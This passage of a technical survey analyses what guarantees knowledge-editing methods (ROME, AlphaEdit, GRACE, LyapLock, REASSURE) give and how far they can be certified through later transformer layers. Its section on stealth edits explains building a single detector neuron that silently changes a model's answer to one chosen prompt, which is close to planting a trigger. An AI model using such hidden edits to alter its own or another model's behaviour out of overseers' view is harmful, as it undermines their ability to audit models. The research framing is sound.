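A guarantee over the ball doesn't show whether the edit is contained, because the edit doesn't stop or weaken at the ball's surface. The slab provides a separate guarantee of containment, since the output moves by at most t‖v\* − Wk\*‖ wherever |b(k)| ≤ t. But someone still has to check that the unrelated prompts produce keys inside the slab.

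ROME's use of C minimizes only the total disturbance across the sampled keys. Their squared shares add up to 1/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), the smallest total that any edit mapping k\* to v\* can achieve. If that total were 100 for a million sampled keys, the root-mean-square share would be 0.01, but a hundred of the keys could receive the full edit.

### Bounds for equivalent and unrelated keys

An edit should give a large share to *equivalent keys*, which come from prompts about the same fact, and a small share to unrelated keys. Yan and colleagues derive a bound for each group. They assume that the edited layer's output affects the answer through a single attention step, which multiplies it by a matrix W_V. Let w_old and w_new be the output weights for "Europe" and "Antarctica", let ε₁ be the lead of "Europe" before the edit, and let ε₂ be the lead that "Antarctica" should have afterwards. Writing β(k)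 for the whitened similarity kᵀC⁻¹k\*, they require for every equivalent key

β(k) ≥ (ε₁ + ε₂) / (‖(w_new − w_old)ᵀW_V‖ ‖v\*‖)

For an unrelated key, let ε₃ be the lead of its original answer over "Antarctica". The requirement is then

|β(k)| ≤ ε₃ / (max ‖w − w_new‖ ‖W_V‖ ‖v\*‖)

where the maximum runs over the output weights w of all tokens.

The proof assumes that a key k retrieves the value β(k)v\*, but by ROME's formula, the edit changes the output by b(k)(v\* − Wk\*). The bounds should therefore use b(k) in place of β(k) and ‖v\* − Wk\*‖ in place of ‖v\*‖. This correction also removes a dependence on the scale of C, because multiplying C by a constant changes β(k) but not b(k).

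Even after this correction, only the lower bound is a requirement, although Yan and colleagues present both bounds as requirements. The product of norms in the lower bound's denominator is the most the edit could achieve if v\* − Wk\* pointed in the ideal direction. A key below that bound therefore can't get the new answer with the desired lead, and a key above it may still fail. If an unrelated key satisfies the upper bound, "Antarctica" can't overtake the original answer, though some third answer might. Satisfying the upper bound isn't necessary, since many keys that violate it would also be safe.

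This example uses the edit's exact effects instead of norms. Suppose the full edit raises "Antarctica" by 10 points relative to any other answer. If "Europe" leads by 3 points before the edit and we want "Antarctica" to lead by 2.3 afterwards, an equivalent key needs a share of at least 0.53. An unrelated key whose right answer leads "Antarctica" by 5 points keeps that answer if its share is below 0.5. Doubling the size of the edit halves both thresholds, to about 0.27 and 0.25, so more rewordings get the new answer, and more unrelated prompts do too.

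A larger edit therefore can't separate two groups of keys whose shares overlap, and measurements by Yan and colleagues on real prompts suggest that such overlap is common. They also found that ROME's new values in LLaMA-2 7B are much longer vectors than the old ones, as one would expect if the edit has to work for keys with small shares.

### Without the single attention step

Yan and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that a single attention step is the most direct route from the edited layer to the answer. In a real model, the change also passes through many other attention steps and MLP blocks. The formula for b(k) still holds because it describes only the edited layer's output.

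The form of the bounds survives too. Suppose the difference between two answers' scores changes by at most L for each unit of change in the edited layer's output. To move it by ε₁ + ε₂, a key needs a share whose absolute value is at least

(ε₁ + ε₂) / (L‖v\* − Wk\*‖)

and a share below ε₃ / (L‖v\* − Wk\*‖) can't let the new answer overtake an unrelated one. But the numerical thresholds do not carry over. Like WARP's product of norms, a proven L allows for the worst case in every layer, so it tends to be very large when there are many. Both thresholds then approach zero, so the lower bound rules out almost no keys and the upper bound protects almost none.

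With many nonlinear later layers, it is also possible for a key with a share of 2 to fail where a key with a share of 1 succeeds. With one linear step, a larger share would always favour the new answer.

The proof has another gap even with a single attention step. It follows only one token and holds the attention weights fixed, although the edited matrix processes every token in the prompt and each token's key has its own share. Since attention weights add up to 1, the upper bound would still protect a prompt if all its tokens satisfied it and the weights stayed fixed. But the weights depend on outputs that the edit changes, so they can shift too.

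### Exact preservation over a subspace

ROME keeps the total disturbance of the sampled keys small. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, try to make it zero for a chosen set. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and compute a projection P that removes every direction in which these keys have a component. Instead of a weight change Δ, they add ΔP. Since PK₀ = 0,

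(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The outputs at the preserved keys don't change. By linearity, the same is true at every weighted sum of those keys, so the guarantee covers the subspace they span. It also holds after any number of edits that use the same projection.

For a single edit, the share that a key receives becomes

b(k) = kᵀPk\* / (k\*ᵀPk\* + λ)

where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weight changes. Because of this penalty, even k\* receives slightly less than the full edit. Outside the preserved subspace, the strongly affected keys still form half-spaces.

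In the earlier example, suppose the preserved keys all lie on the horizontal axis, and let λ = 0. The projection removes the first entry, which gives b(k) = k₂/4. The share of the preserved key (10, 0) is now 0, compared with 1.2 under ROME with C = I. But protecting the axis disturbs some other keys more. The share of (10, −5), which is not preserved, goes from 0.4 to −1.25.

The exact guarantee requires directions in which no preserved key has any component. According to *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026), there are typically none, because the 100,000 preserved keys together extend in every direction. An exact projection would then remove the whole edit. Fang and colleagues avoid this by removing only the directions with eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ above 0.01. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the preserved keys extend in each direction. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the projection is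 also approximate because the preserved keys are a finite sample.

With a cut-off, the output is guaranteed to stay fixed only for keys that lie entirely within the removed directions. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen directions exceed the cut-off in the layer they examined in Llama-3-8B, where keys have 14,336 entries. A real key usually also has a component in the other directions, which the edit can act on.

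For the preserved keys, a weaker guarantee remains. If τ is the cut-off, then

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ τ‖ΔP‖²

where each side uses the sum of squared entries. The left side is the total squared change in the outputs at the preserved keys. The inequality holds because, in each direction that the projection keeps, the squared components of the preserved keys add up to at most τ. (If an implementation averages K₀K₀ᵀ over the keys, the bound applies to the average squared change.) This is a guarantee for the preserved keys as a group, and it weakens as the accumulated weight change grows.

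Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that limiting the size of the weight change matters more than the projection. When they switched off AlphaEdit's projection, edit success and the preservation of other facts barely changed over most of the range of λ they tried. Raising λ from 0.00001 to 10, with the projection on, greatly improved both. Lowering the cut-off so that the projection removed more directions protected unrelated facts better but made many edits fail, because the removed directions also carried information the edits needed.

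### Preserved keys after many edits

Tests of long editing sequences often use CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert, each with prompts about nearby facts that should stay the same. After Fang and colleagues made 2,000 such edits to LLaMA3-8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the edits, but the score for nearby facts had fallen from 89.5% to 67.9%. MEMIT, an extension of ROME that makes many edits at once, had a much lower score for nearby facts, 51.6%.

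Liu, Liu and Li directly measured the change at the preserved keys. Over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's total change kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's, although MEMIT uses no projection. They then ran longer sequences of single edits and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. On LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's success rate was 97.3% after 300 edits and zero after 5,000. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, it was still 82.6% after 10,000.

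BetaEdit restores a penalty on changes at the preserved keys and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits to include the keys of earlier edits. On LLaMA3-8B, its success rate was still 73.2% after 10,000 edits, but accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2%.

In the same experiments, when Liu, Liu and Li took the key at the prompt's last token instead of the subject's last token, success on LLaMA3-8B after 300 edits fell from 96.8% to 54.7%, even with a term protecting earlier edits. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys are similar and each edit strongly affects the others.

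*EvoEdit* (2025) also updates the projection as editing proceeds, because AlphaEdit's fixed projection protects only the original facts. As evidence that the problem grows, *EvoEdit* reports that the combined size of the earlier edits' keys after projection increases with the number of edits. Some of this increase is automatic, since every edit adds another key to the total.

*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) protects a smaller region exactly. Its method, GEDIT, finds a core subspace that accounts for a chosen share of the variation in keys, such as 85%, and allows no change within it. After 10,000 single edits to GPT-J, accuracy on unrelated CounterFact prompts had fallen from 14.3% to 6.1% with GEDIT and to 3.6% with AlphaEdit. GEDIT's guarantee held exactly throughout, but it covers only the core subspace, and real keys extend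 outside it.

They also prove that an edit's own key receives a share E/(1 + E) of the edit, where E is the edit's *editability*. An editability of 2, for example, gives the key two-thirds of the edit. For MEMIT, E equals k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* divided by the strength of the preservation penalty. In 10,000 test edits, those with low editability often failed but did little damage to other facts, while those with high editability succeeded more often and did more damage. GEDIT therefore adjusts the penalty for each edit to reach a chosen editability.

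A different kind of guarantee limits the change over time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LyapLock*, define the preservation loss after each edit as the total squared change at the preserved keys, and set a limit D on its long-run average. The method keeps a running score Z, which rises by a constant a times the excess whenever the loss is above D and falls, down to a floor, when the loss is below it. A higher score gives preservation more weight in the next edit. Adding up this rule over T edits gives

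average loss ≤ D + (Z_{T+1} − Z₁) / (aT)

The long-run average therefore stays within D as long as Z grows more slowly than the number of edits. The guarantee covers only a sum over keys, averaged over time, so one preserved fact can still change completely.

The limit helped in practice when Wang and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B in batches of 100. LyapLock kept the loss within the chosen limit, while the loss kept growing with AlphaEdit and the other methods they compared. The score for nearby facts fell from 89.7% before editing to 69.0% with LyapLock and 53.0% with AlphaEdit. On general language tests, the other methods' scores fell almost to zero by 10,000 edits, while LyapLock still did well after 20,000.

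All these methods restrict which keys an edit affects, or how strongly. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies the direction in which the edit moves the activations. In some directions, a model's activations hardly vary in normal use, so a change of a given size is much larger relative to the usual variation. If every edit pushes the same way, this relative distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits. AlphaEdit's projection does not prevent this, because it acts on the keys and does not constrain the direction v\* − Wk\*.

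The result relies on the strong assumptions that edits are small and that the model's main directions of variation stay fixed, although Ren and colleagues found that the low-variation directions shift quickly during repeated editing. They also don't claim that these directions carry important information. In their experiments, greater distortion went with lower scores on unrelated questions for ROME and MEMIT (rank correlations of −0.91 and −0.73), but not for AlphaEdit (0.03). Even with AlphaEdit, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters fell from 15.5% on such questions before editing to 8.0% after a sequence of edits, though its results on mathematical reasoning tests hardly changed after 100 edits.

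## What can an edit that acts only inside a region guarantee?

A rank-one weight edit affects almost every key to some degree. A *gated edit* first tests whether the activation lies inside a chosen region and changes the computation only if it does. The region is part of the edited model, and every activation outside it keeps its original output.

### A patch for one region of a small network

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) describes REASSURE, a method that repairs small ReLU networks in this way. REASSURE takes an input that the network gets wrong and finds the input's *linear region*, the polytope around it in which no unit switches on or off. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and adds the output of a smaller network, called the patch, to the original network's output.

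The patch has two parts. An affine function p(x) = cx + d makes the correction. Fu and Li find it with a linear program, using duality to avoid listing the polytope's vertices. A *support network* g(x) determines where the correction applies. If the region consists of the inputs with aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for every i, then g is 1 throughout the region and 0 wherever some inequality fails by at least 1/γ. The editor chooses the steepness γ. The patch combines the two parts as

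h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + Kg(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + Kg(x) − K)

where K is at least as large as |p(x)| for every permitted input. When g is 1, the K terms cancel and h equals p. When g is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive number, so h is exactly 0.

Fu and Li's example is a network that computes ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) for two inputs between 0 and 1. Its output should lie between 0 and 2, but at (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. That point is in the linear region where both units are on and the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. The correction printed in the paper, −½x₁ − ½x₂, fixes the values that are too high but gives −0.3 at the corner (0.2, 0.4), which is too low. The correction 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − x₂ works. It changes the output to 2.5x₁ − 0.5, which runs from 0 to 2 because x₁ runs from 0.2 to 1 in this region. With γ = 10, the patch adds nothing at (0.3, 0.2), where the first unit is off by a wide enough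 margin, so the output there remains 0.4.

The patch fades out across a thin band between the region and the untouched inputs. Fu and Li prove that, for a large enough γ, the patch changes nothing in linear regions that don't touch the repaired one, and never makes a correct neighbouring region incorrect. They compared REASSURE with the decoupled networks of Sotoudeh and Thakur on a collision-avoidance network with three inputs. After repairs to 50 faulty regions, REASSURE had made none of 79 correct regions incorrect, while the decoupled network had made 8% of them incorrect. Accuracy was 98.1% with REASSURE and 83.8% with the decoupled network.

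The patch can also start at an intermediate layer, so that the region contains activations instead of inputs. The change is then local in activation space but not in input space, because very different inputs can produce similar activations. Fu and Li patched a late layer of an image classifier to correct 50 images, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

REASSURE needs linear regions, which transformers generally don't have because attention multiplies activations by one another. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead trains patches for regions around individual inputs, and splits a region in two if the repair doesn't work throughout it.

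### GRACE: a list of balls

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) applied gating to language models. GRACE makes a stream of corrections to a model already in use without changing its weights. It adds a list of entries, called the *codebook*, to one layer. Each entry holds a key, a value, a radius and the desired answer. The key is the activation that entered the layer when the model made a mistake.

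For a new prompt, the edited model goes through these steps:

1. The earlier layers compute the activation h as usual.
2. GRACE finds the stored key nearest to h in ordinary Euclidean distance.
3. If that distance is less than the key's radius, the layer outputs the stored value. Otherwise it computes its normal output.

To find the value for the Slovenia edit, GRACE would start from a random vector and adjust it over 100 steps of gradient descent until the later layers output "Antarctica". The rest of the model stays frozen.

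The editor must also choose which token's activation to test and which to replace. For models that generate text, Hartvigsen and colleagues use the prompt's final token, so the key for "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" comes from "of". ROME would take it from "Slovenia". For classifiers, Hartvigsen and colleagues copy the value to every position.

### What holds by construction

Inside the region, the layer outputs the same vector at the tested position for every activation. In a transformer, however, the later layers also read the other positions, which differ from prompt to prompt, so the margin can still vary. If the later layers read only the fixed vector, a single run of the model at the stored value would give the margin for every activation in the region, and a bound like WARP's on how fast the margin can fall would be unnecessary.

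For activations outside the region, the edit does not change the layer's output. The later layers receive the same input as before the edit, so the model's answer is also unchanged, no matter how many nonlinear layers follow. This half of the guarantee covers the model's answer without requiring a bound on those layers.

Confining edits to regions also makes damage easy to trace. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 381 corrections to a BERT model that sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic, and its accuracy on older cases fell from 99% to 81%. Since nothing changes outside the regions, false hits must account for the whole loss.

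Each edit's region is the ball around its key, minus any points nearer to another key. Only the nearest key's radius counts, so an activation can lie well inside one key's ball and still miss that key's edit because it is slightly nearer to another key with a smaller radius. The condition for being nearer to one key than another is linear in h, so the boundaries between keys are flat and the region still has an exact formula.

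Other gated edits keep the guarantee outside the region but act differently inside it. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) trains a small network to score the activation and adds an edit vector if the score passes a threshold. Adding a vector shifts the region instead of collapsing it to a point, so a proof about the answer would have to cover every shifted activation. The region a trained gate selects also has no simple shape.

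Singh (2026) argues in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* that any change to a hidden activation spreads to the scores of all tokens in ways that are hard to bound. Singh's editor, INLAY, therefore raises the score of one token at the output, which leaves every other score at that step unchanged. Its gate compares embeddings from a separate sentence encoder, so the region is in that encoder's embedding space rather than in the model's own activations.

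### How the balls change as edits accumulate

Each correction to a GRACE model can alter the regions of earlier ones. Suppose the new activation is at distance d from the nearest key, whose radius is r, and let ε be the radius of a new entry. GRACE applies one of three rules:

- **Add.** If d is greater than r + ε, it creates a new entry with radius ε.
- **Expand.** If d is at most r + ε and the two wanted answers are the same, it creates no entry and increases the old radius to r + ε, which is enough to reach the new activation.
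- **Split.** If d is at most r + ε and the answers differ, it creates a new entry and sets both radii to d/2, so the two balls only touch.

The table follows five corrections in one dimension, with ε = 1.

| Correction | Activation | Wanted answer | Rule | Keys and radii afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | add | 0 ± 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | A | expand | 0 ± 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | A | expand | 0 ± 3 |
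| 4 | 4.5 | B | add | 0 ± 3, 4.5 ± 1 |
| 5 | 2 | C | split | 0 ± 1, 2 ± 1, 4.5 ± 1 |

The fourth correction undoes the third, although the two balls don't overlap. The activation 2.5 is now nearer to the key at 4.5 than to the key at 0, but it lies outside that key's radius, so the model goes back to its original mistake. The fifth correction does more harm because it puts both 1.5 and 2.5 within the ball around 2, so the model answers C to two prompts it had been taught to answer with A.

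A stored key always keeps its own edit, because its distance from itself is zero and the earlier layers never change. This guarantee doesn't cover activations that were added when a region expanded.

Expansion keeps the codebook small when many corrections share an answer. Hartvigsen and colleagues needed 137 entries for 1,000 corrections on zsRE, a question-answering dataset. They needed 1,341 entries for 1,392 corrections when replacing invented sentences in biographies, because nearly every correction was unique.

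Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2025) later reported much larger codebooks in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*. A GRACE ball around one prompt usually contains few of its rewordings, so they describe adding paraphrases of each edit as further entries. GRACE then needed 1,682 entries for 300 CounterFact edits, or more than five per edit, and 658 for 1,000 zsRE edits.

They also counted conflicts under these rules, which GRACE shares with a related editor called MELO. After 50 edits, the codebook had 269 entries, 24 edits had been forgotten, and 21 entries had a smaller radius. After 300 edits, it had 1,554 entries, 301 edits had been forgotten, and 268 entries had a smaller radius. The number forgotten can exceed 300 presumably because it includes the added paraphrases. The number of entries grew about sixfold and the number of forgotten edits more than twelvefold, as expected if conflicts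 arise between pairs of entries.

Splitting is wasteful because it shrinks the old ball in every direction, including away from the new key. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026), a successor to GRACE, avoids this. It scales keys to unit length and matches a query to a key if the cosine of the angle between them passes a fixed threshold. When a new edit conflicts with an old one, HoReN adds a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged. If a query matches both keys, HoReN uses the entry whose key matches better, so the old edit loses only the part of its region that is closer to the new key.

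### Detector neurons

GRACE's lookup requires extra program logic inside the model. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) builds the membership test from a single neuron, using only operations that language models already contain.

The method relies on normalisation. Before an MLP block, most transformers divide the activation by its length, in some models after subtracting the average of its entries, and then rescale each entry by a learned weight. Once the learned rescaling is undone, every activation lies on a sphere of radius 1. Let x be such an activation and k the one produced by the prompt that needs correcting. In its simplest form, the detector neuron computes

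α(x·k − 1 + θ)

where θ is a small threshold and α is a large gain. The result is positive exactly when x·k > 1 − θ. Both vectors have length 1, so x·k is the cosine of the angle between them, and

‖x − k‖² = 2 − 2x·k

The neuron therefore fires exactly when x is within a distance √(2θ) of k, which is GRACE's test for a ball of that radius. Sutton and colleagues use θ = 0.005, so the neuron fires when the cosine is above 0.995, which means a distance below 0.1 and an angle below about 5.7 degrees.

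A linear threshold selects a half-space, as in a rank-one edit, but on a sphere it selects only a small cap. After normalisation, the keys (3, 4) and (6, 8), which received different shares under ROME, become the same point, and no activation can trigger the detector more strongly than k itself. Before normalisation, the region is a cone, which contains vectors of any length that point in nearly the same direction as k.

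### Inserted blocks and overwritten neurons

The detector needs a place in the model. One option is to insert a new block, which changes the activation z to

J(z) = z + W₂ ReLU(W₁ρ(z) + b)

Each edit's detector is a row of W₁, and its correction is a column of W₂. Gradient descent finds a correction that makes the later layers give the wanted answer. The function ρ subtracts a fixed average activation, computed from Wikipedia text, and scales the result to length 1. Subtracting the average spreads the activations more widely over the sphere, which lowers the upper bound that Sutton and colleagues can guarantee on the probability of false hits.

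When every detector is off, ReLU sets each response to exactly zero, so J(z) = z and the model behaves just as it did before the edit. Deleting an edit's row and column removes it completely.

Inside the cap, the correction is not constant as it is in GRACE. Sutton and colleagues set the gain so that the response is 50 at the key. At a distance d from the key it is

50(1 − d²/2θ)

With θ = 0.005, a prompt at distance 0.05 receives 75% of the correction, and one at 0.09 receives only 19%. The model can therefore still give its old answer to a prompt inside the region. To guarantee at least 80% of the correction, the radius has to shrink from 0.1 to about 0.045.

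The second option is to overwrite a neuron in one of the model's own MLP blocks. This adds no new parts, but the guarantee outside the region is no longer exact, for three reasons.

The first is that the edit replaces a neuron the model was already using. Sutton and colleagues choose the one with the smallest incoming weights, but every prompt that used it loses its contribution, however far the prompt's activation is from the edited region. In GPT-J, accuracy on a short science test fell from 48.90% to 48.44% after a single edit. It fell by the same amount when they set the neuron to zero without adding an edit, so the loss came from removing the neuron. Scores on three other short tests did not change at the reported precision.

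Many language models use smooth activation functions that are close to zero, but not exactly zero, for negative inputs. This makes little difference here because the gain is so large. At a cosine of 0.994, just outside the cap, the detector's value is already −10, where these functions are practically zero.

A larger inaccuracy can arise in models such as Llama, whose MLP blocks have no constant term to hold the threshold. Sutton and colleagues find a direction in which all activations have nearly the same component, and use that component in place of the constant. Any variation in the component moves the cap's boundary. If r is the ratio of x's component to k's, the neuron fires when x·k > (1 − θ)r. A ratio of 0.99 lowers the cosine threshold from 0.995 to 0.985, which widens the radius from 0.1 to 0.17. At a ratio of 1.01, the neuron can't fire.

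### Detectors that trigger each other

If two detectors fire on the same activation, an inserted block adds both corrections, because it has no nearest-key rule to choose between them. The sum may produce neither of the intended answers.

Sutton and colleagues check for this by multiplying W₁ by its own transpose, which compares every pair of detectors at once. They then remove the problematic edits or tighten their thresholds. They give the cut-off as θ, but by the detector's definition it should be 1 − θ after dividing out the gain. The check finds every pair in which one edit's key lies inside the other's cap, but it misses some overlaps. Two caps of radius 0.1 overlap whenever their centres are less than about 0.2 apart, so two keys 0.15 apart pass the check even though some activations between them would trigger both detectors.

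Such collisions were rare in their experiments. With 10,000 edits from a version of CounterFact stored in one inserted block, Llama 3 8B gave the corrected answer for 99.83% of the edited prompts, and GPT-J did for all of them. When Sutton and colleagues ran GRACE on prompts from the same dataset, it never had to change a radius.

Rizwan and colleagues also used CounterFact and found hundreds of conflicts with far fewer edits, probably because of what each group stored. Sutton and colleagues wanted each edit to affect a single prompt, so they used one small region per edit and did not measure whether the edit also applied to rewordings. Rizwan and colleagues tried to cover the rewordings too, which puts many more entries close together. Sutton and colleagues expect GRACE to produce more false hits when the edited prompts are related, and call this a normal drawback of making edits generalise.

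## How far does a guarantee at the edited layer reach towards the model's answer?

A guarantee at the edited layer applies to the vectors that layer produces, but the word the user sees also depends on the later layers. WARP edits next to the output, so little processing remains after the edit. In ROME, many attention steps and MLP blocks follow the edit because it is made in a middle layer.

A gated edit leaves the answer unchanged when the activation is outside its region, however many layers follow. Guaranteeing the answer is harder inside the region, where the edit changes the activation and the later layers must turn that change into the right answer.

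### The answer depends on every position

A left-to-right model computes the activation at "Slovenia" from the text up to that token. "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" and "Slovenia has its capital in" therefore produce the same key, and ROME changes the layer's output at that position by the same amount. After the edit, the first prompt should get "Antarctica" and the second should still get "Ljubljana", so a region of subject keys can't determine the answer, however small it is.

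The two prompts differ at their other positions, which later attention steps combine with the edited one. Suppose a single attention step decides the answer. The last token gives weight a to the "Slovenia" position, which favours "Antarctica" by 10 points after the edit, and weight 1 − a to the other positions, which favour "Europe" by 5. The margin of "Antarctica" is then

10a − 5(1 − a) = 15a − 5

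which is positive only if a is above 1/3. Attention computes its weights from scores. If the two scores are equal, a is 0.5 and the margin is 2.5. If a rewording lowers the score of "Slovenia" by 1, a falls to 0.27 and the margin to −1.0, although the edited layer's output at "Slovenia" is the same in both cases.

Some information also bypasses the edited matrix at its own position. Each block adds its output to the vector it received, so that vector continues towards the answer along with the edited output.

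A full guarantee therefore needs a *joint region*, which is a set of activations for all positions together:

for every (h₁, …, hₙ) in S, m(h₁, …, hₙ) > 0

Here n is the number of tokens, hₜ is the whole vector that leaves the edited block at position t, and m is the margin of the wanted answer. For eight tokens of GPT-2, whose activations have 768 entries, S has 6,144 dimensions. Each prompt length needs its own region, because a nine-token prompt has a ninth vector that a region for eight tokens doesn't cover.

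The simplest joint region lets the vector at each position vary within its own ball, independently of the other positions. The proof must therefore also hold for many impossible combinations, such as the vector for "Slovenia" from one prompt next to the vector for "of" from another.

### Answers longer than one token

After the model generates the first token of its answer, it runs again with that token added to the text. The new token has its own activation at the edited layer, and a weight edit acts on that activation too.

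If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a positive margin determines the next token but not that token's activation at the edited layer. The earlier layers compute that activation from their own activations for the whole prompt, which the region does not cover. A proof about a ten-token answer would need ten joint regions, each covering one more position than the last, and would have to show that every new activation falls inside its region.

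If the model samples its tokens, a positive margin doesn't guarantee even the first one. When the wanted token's logit exceeds each of the 31,999 others by at least m, its probability is at least 1/(1 + 31,999e⁻ᵐ). Guaranteeing a probability of 99% this way requires a margin of about 15.

### Multiplying the worst case of each layer

The simplest way to extend the guarantee through the later layers is to bound how much each one can stretch distances. A function has a *Lipschitz constant* L if moving its input by any distance δ moves its output by at most Lδ. Multiplying the constants of consecutive layers gives a Lipschitz constant for all of them together.

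Suppose the answer stays the same as long as the final activation moves by less than 1, and that ten later layers each stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.5. Together they can stretch a distance by a factor of up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The guarantee then covers displacements at the edited layer only up to 1/58, or about 0.017. With twenty such layers, the limit would be about 0.0003.

In practice, the constants are usually larger than 1.5. Each block adds its output to its input, so the usual bound for a block starts at 1 before counting anything the block computes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports bounds between 9.4 and 25.7 for the four blocks of a toy transformer with eight-entry activations. The product of the four bounds is about 57,000. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) reports bounds between 160,000 and 600,000 per block for five blocks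 of TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks.

Like WARP's product of norms, these products greatly overstate how much the layers usually amplify a change. If one layer triples the first entry of a vector and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the reverse, the two layers together leave the vector unchanged, but the product of their constants is 9.

One could instead train a model to have small constants. Agarwal and colleagues object that this forces attention to spread its weights evenly, while many tasks require it to pick out particular tokens. They add that such training has reduced accuracy and produced only small certified radii.

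### Attention and normalisation

For attention, no single constant works for all possible activations. Take a position with activation q that attends to two earlier positions with activations c and −c, where all three are single numbers. If the model uses these numbers directly as queries, keys and values, the attention scores are qc and −qc, and the output is

c · tanh(cq)

The slope of this function at q = 0 is c², which can be arbitrarily large because c can be. Moving q from 0 to 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 if c = 1 and by 76 if c = 100.

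Normalisation helps by limiting the size of the activations. LayerNorm, a common form, subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The squares of the d resulting entries then add up to d, so a normalised GPT-2 activation with 768 entries has length √768, or about 28, before the learned rescaling. If c in the example is such a vector, the slope can't exceed 768. Attention after normalisation therefore has a finite constant, though often a large one.

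Zhang and colleagues also use the normalisation rule to limit individual entries. Since the entries average zero and their squares add to d, no entry can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value. In a small two-layer model where each embedding entry could vary by 0.1, the calculated output range had an average width of 4,481 without such rules and 8.3 with this one. The limit holds at any depth, but it can't prove much alone because it allows every activation that normalisation could produce.

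Normalisation can also magnify differences between vectors, because it divides by the standard deviation, which is small when a vector's entries are nearly equal. Implementations typically add 0.00001 to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, but distances can still grow by a factor of up to about 316. A useful proof has to show that the standard deviation stays well above zero throughout the region.

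### Following the region through the layers

*Bound propagation* gives tighter results than a product of constants because it uses the particular region. It finds lower and upper limits, usually linear functions of earlier values, that hold throughout the region for every number the model computes. The property holds if the lower limit on the final margin is positive. A negative lower limit is inconclusive because the true margin may still be positive.

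Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed the first such method for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They had to handle attention, which multiplies quantities that both vary within the region and makes the output at each position depend on all the other positions.

A small example shows how the multiplication loosens the limits. Let x and y each lie between 1 and 3. Shi and colleagues' formula gives the upper limit

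xy ≤ 3x + y − 3

At x = 1 and y = 3 this limit is exact, since it and the product are both 3. At x = 3 and y = 1 the product is still 3, but the limit is 7. Swapping x and y gives another valid limit, x + 3y − 3, which is exact at the second point and too high at the first. Any weighted average of the two limits is also valid.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, search for the best average at each multiplication. On six-layer sentiment classifiers, their method certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those from Shi and colleagues' method. On one of the two datasets, finding the largest radius for a sentence took 16 minutes on average, compared with 11 seconds. The hidden layers had 512 entries, only one word varied in each sentence, and the models used a simplified normalisation that doesn't divide by the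 standard deviation.

Limiting each number separately also loses information about how the numbers depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three attention weights in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the second weight to equal the first. But attention weights must add up to 1, and the three lower limits already do, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

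In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) found the tightest possible limit that uses only a separate range for each attention score. They proved that the worst case puts every score at one end of its range, and that only a few such combinations need checking. They tested the method on small image classifiers. A tighter limit would require tracking how the scores vary together, or how they vary with the vectors that attention combines.

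### Certifying GPT-2 with a sampled error term

Bounds propagated through a model one layer at a time get looser with each layer. Zhang and colleagues tried to certify which token each attention head weights most in their four-layer toy model. Layer-by-layer propagation certified 12.5% of cases in the third layer and none in the fourth.

They therefore approximate all the layers at once, by computing the derivative of the output with respect to the embeddings at one actual prompt and treating the model as linear near that prompt. An error term has to cover the difference between this linear approximation and the model.

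This method reached the output of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Its region is joint, meaning that every entry of every token's embedding can vary at once. The table gives the share of 50 prompts for which the model's top next token, from a vocabulary of 50,257, stayed the same.

| Allowed change in each embedding entry | Certified | No change found by attack |
|---|---|---|
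| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues estimate the error by sampling points in the region and multiplying by a safety factor, so these certificates are not full proofs. With a factor of 1.5, an attack changed the model's answer for two certified cases. They raised the factor to 2 and found no false certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a small BERT model.

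They defend the sampled estimate on the grounds that, on the toy model, it was at most 1.33% of a fully proved upper bound. But that comparison can't show that the estimate is large enough, because the true error could lie anywhere between the two. Another of their results suggests that the estimate is sometimes too small. In the toy model's last layer, they certified 34 of 40 cases (85%) at one radius, while their attack had already broken 8 (20%). If both figures refer to the same 40 cases, at least two of the certificates are false.

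### Proving that an edit removes one skill and keeps another

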